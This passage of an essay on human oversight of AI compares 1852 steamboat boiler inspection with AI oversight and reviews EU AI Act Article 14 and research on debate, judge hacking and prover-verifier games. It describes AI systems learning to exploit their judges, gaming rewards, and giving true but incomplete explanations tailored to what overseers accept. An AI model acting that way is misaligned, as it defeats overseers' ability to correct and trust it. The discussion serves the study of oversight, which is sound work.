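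A second law, passed in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, so a boiler at that limit had to withstand 165. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would normally leak or crack during the test instead of exploding. The law also required an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case, which crews could not tamper with, and it let inspectors license engineers. The inspectors did not need Clausius's two laws of thermodynamics, published only two years earlier, or the concept of entropy, which he had not yet named.

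Langlois and colleagues calculated the number of explosions per billion person-miles, where a person-mile is one person travelling one mile. They also projected what would have happened if the pattern from before the second law had continued:

| Year | Actual explosions | Projected explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

For 1853, this means about five explosions instead of 22. By contrast, Langlois and colleagues could not separate any effect of the 1838 law from the longer trend.

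The explosion rate had already fallen from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to under 6 in 1851, and much of the improvement came from small changes made by mechanics. On older boats, for example, the main engine drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fire burning at the dock, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Mechanics fixed this with a new kind of pump that kept working at the dock. River engineers had long known that explosions were more common when the water was low, though they did not know why.

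The new pumps spread just before 1852, and an 1849 government report brought the Franklin Institute's findings to many more readers. The 1852 law may therefore not explain all of the later drop, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

A device with a stronger scientific basis than the water test was less successful. The inventor Cadwallader Evans drew on the Franklin Institute's research to design a safety guard with an alloy that was supposed to melt and warn the engineer when a boiler got too hot. By 1855 the Treasury had installed the guard on hundreds of boats. According to Bernhardt, it apparently did not work well. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and their resistance ended the device's use by the early 1860s.

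Boiler inspection is therefore a counterexample to the first premise if that premise means overseers must know the full theory of what they oversee. The inspectors did rely on knowing that iron which holds at 165 pounds of pressure will normally hold at 110. They could not have learned this from thermodynamics, which does not cover the strength of iron. Nobody has an equally simple test for AI. A system that passes a hard exam can still fail at a task that people find easier, so passing does not guarantee a margin of safety in ordinary use.

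Many people also died while engineers were learning to make boilers safe. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate of 3,270 deaths from steamboat explosions in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) reports that progress with pressure vessels was largely empirical for decades, as designers and operators learned from accidents. Accidents continued after 1852. Design World reports that an insurance company began promoting boiler inspections a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, and that American mechanical engineers published a code for testing boilers in 1884.

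Each explosion was limited to one place, and engineers could examine the wreckage and improve the rules. Learning from accidents would be much more dangerous with an AI system that ran in thousands of places at once, because all the copies could fail in the same way before anyone noticed.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Companies must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and detect when something goes wrong. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

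Article 14 requires overseers to know a system's capacities and limitations, not to have the kind of explanation that Yampolskiy thinks is impossible. Similarly, an engineer can know a boiler's maximum pressure without following its molecules. An overseer of the mortgage system could meet the requirement by knowing, for instance, that its forecasts are poor for self-employed applicants, even if she has never seen the network's weights.

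Like the law of 1838, the article does not itself say how to test whether an overseer understands a system well enough. Technical standards can supply such tests, but somebody first has to find ones that work. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the article says at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control. The rule helps only if the two people don't make the same mistake, as they might if both tend to trust the machine.

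These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act that summer and delayed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, the oversight rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a date of August 2028.

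### Whether simpler explanations will come in time

Optimists can accept that overseers need some understanding and still reject the pessimistic conclusion, because they expect people to simplify explanations of AI systems, as happened with thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. Even if they are right, it matters how long this takes. Simplification took about four decades for thermodynamics and five years for quantum mechanics.

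AI systems change much faster than that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on the same set of logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of them, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, solved 60.5%. If researchers needed five years to explain how a system works and a new version appeared every six months, ten newer versions would be out by the time they finished. Physicists never had this problem, because the spectrum of hydrogen is the same now as it was in 1913.

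Old explanations remain useful if successive versions have enough in common. The properties of steam, for example, stayed the same as boilers changed. Langlois and colleagues add that the steamboat engine reached its basic form by the end of the 1830s, which allowed mechanics to improve it steadily. Researchers may likewise discover principles that hold for many AI systems. The optimistic reply depends on such principles, because an explanation that covers only one version will seldom be ready in time.

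A second difference from physics is that a trained system, unlike a law of nature, may adapt to the person examining it. Suppose a human judge catches 90 of a system's 100 wrong answers. Training that rewards approved answers will make the system more likely to produce answers like the ten she missed. After several rounds she may catch a much smaller share, a problem researchers call judge hacking. This can happen even if her judgement is no worse and nobody meant to deceive her.

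Steamboats had the locked valve because a crew might interfere with an open one, but the boiler itself could not learn what the inspector would look for. An AI system that adapts to its judges could produce explanations that are simple and convincing but wrong. Clearer explanations would then make people more confident without improving oversight.

### Letting AI systems argue

Since people may not understand a system in time, some researchers want other AI systems to help them judge its answers. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge, a person or another AI system, decides which is right. They hope that a judge who could not find a mistake alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. Yampolskiy worries that AI systems could tailor lies to their listeners, and he is surprised that anyone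 would expose people to competing explanations from them.

Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped in a study by Khan and colleagues in which the judge could not see some of the evidence. A study by Kenton and colleagues, in which judges could see the relevant information, found weak effects or none. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another 2024 result, in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

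Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. One AI system, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. Another, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluates solutions with only the proposer's argument. The last column below shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

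| Task | Debaters (share of problems solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

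With a simpler prompt, the first gain was only 7.3 points. The results near zero could easily be chance.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues think it works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic took part. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique achieved most of the gain at a lower cost.

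Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell whether either failure alone would have been enough. Scoring the judges required tasks with solutions that a computer could check, but overseers most need help with questions that have no such check.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from the critic. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure that may suit weak judges better. Two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree, and the judge assesses the outcome. With the weakest of three judges, this did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with the two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. An agreed answer is easier to assess than a debate, but it gives the judge less protection if both advisers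 make the same mistake.

People have judged debates too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), 507 people took part in five experiments about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. After the debate, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one statement instead, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

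The improvement after debate is encouraging but easy to overestimate. Judges started at 41.3% correct, so they would have gained almost 9 points just by giving up their false beliefs and guessing at random. With about 100 people in each experiment, the remaining 7.6 points could be chance. More than 40% of the judges were still wrong after reading the debate. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. The share of correct answers rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The change was not statistically significant, though they describe it as evidence that the benefit carries over.

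Groups of people did better, and weighted voting raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But discussion could do harm. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave in more often than minorities with the wrong answer, even when the correct minority was more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The models already knew more about the topics than the people did, so they had less room to improve. Still, the results are a reason to test weaker AI models before replacing human judges with them.

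None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, so they can't show how much judge hacking such training would cause. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 that did train them. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward than a standard method of training on AI feedback did. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

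### Solutions written to be checked

Researchers have also tried to make answers easier to judge. Some solutions are much easier to check than to find. If a system claims that 1,001 is not prime because 7 × 143 = 1,001, a reader can confirm it with one multiplication, without trusting the system or knowing how it found the factors.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong AI model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller, weaker model, the verifier, could evaluate. This training may make the prover less accurate, a drawback researchers call a legibility tax. The prover has to make its solutions both correct and easy to check, and a correct solution may be harder to make checkable than a slightly worse one.

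*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and does not change during training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a small AI verifier can check. In the experiments, the solutions became easier to check without losing accuracy. But the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers, and a text that suits the verifier may not suit a person.

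A translator's solution may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, as some of OpenAI's written proofs differ from their Lean versions. An overseer can still use the solution to check whether the answer is correct, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But she can't rely on it to predict how the system will behave next time, because a good argument for a decision may not be the reason the system made it.

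### When a simple explanation misleads

The mortgage system shows how a short explanation can go wrong. Suppose it adds up points and approves anyone with a total of zero or more. One applicant gets −3 for her income, −2 for her debts and +4 for the other 98 facts together. Her total is −1, so the system rejects her and lists her income and debts as the reasons. That explanation is useful to her, since one more point on either would have changed the decision.

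A second applicant has the same income and debts but gets +6 for the other facts. His total is +1, so the system approves him. Although the first explanation was good advice for the first applicant, an overseer who took it as a general rule for how the system decides would have wrongly predicted a rejection here.

An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose the −3 in the first case was for the applicant's district, and the system mentioned only her debts. Lower debts would still have changed the decision, so an overseer who tested the stated reason would find it true. The overseer would discover the district's effect only by thinking to change the district. A system that has learned which reasons people accept could repeatedly give them true but incomplete explanations.

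Overseers can partly guard against this by using explanations to predict decisions they have not seen. Suppose an overseer predicts 100 new decisions and gets 95 right. The explanation is then a fair summary for similar applicants, and the five failures can help her find what it omits. If she gets only 60 right, she should not rely on it, however clear it sounds. She should choose the new cases herself, because a system that adapts to its overseers may explain itself well only in the cases they usually check.
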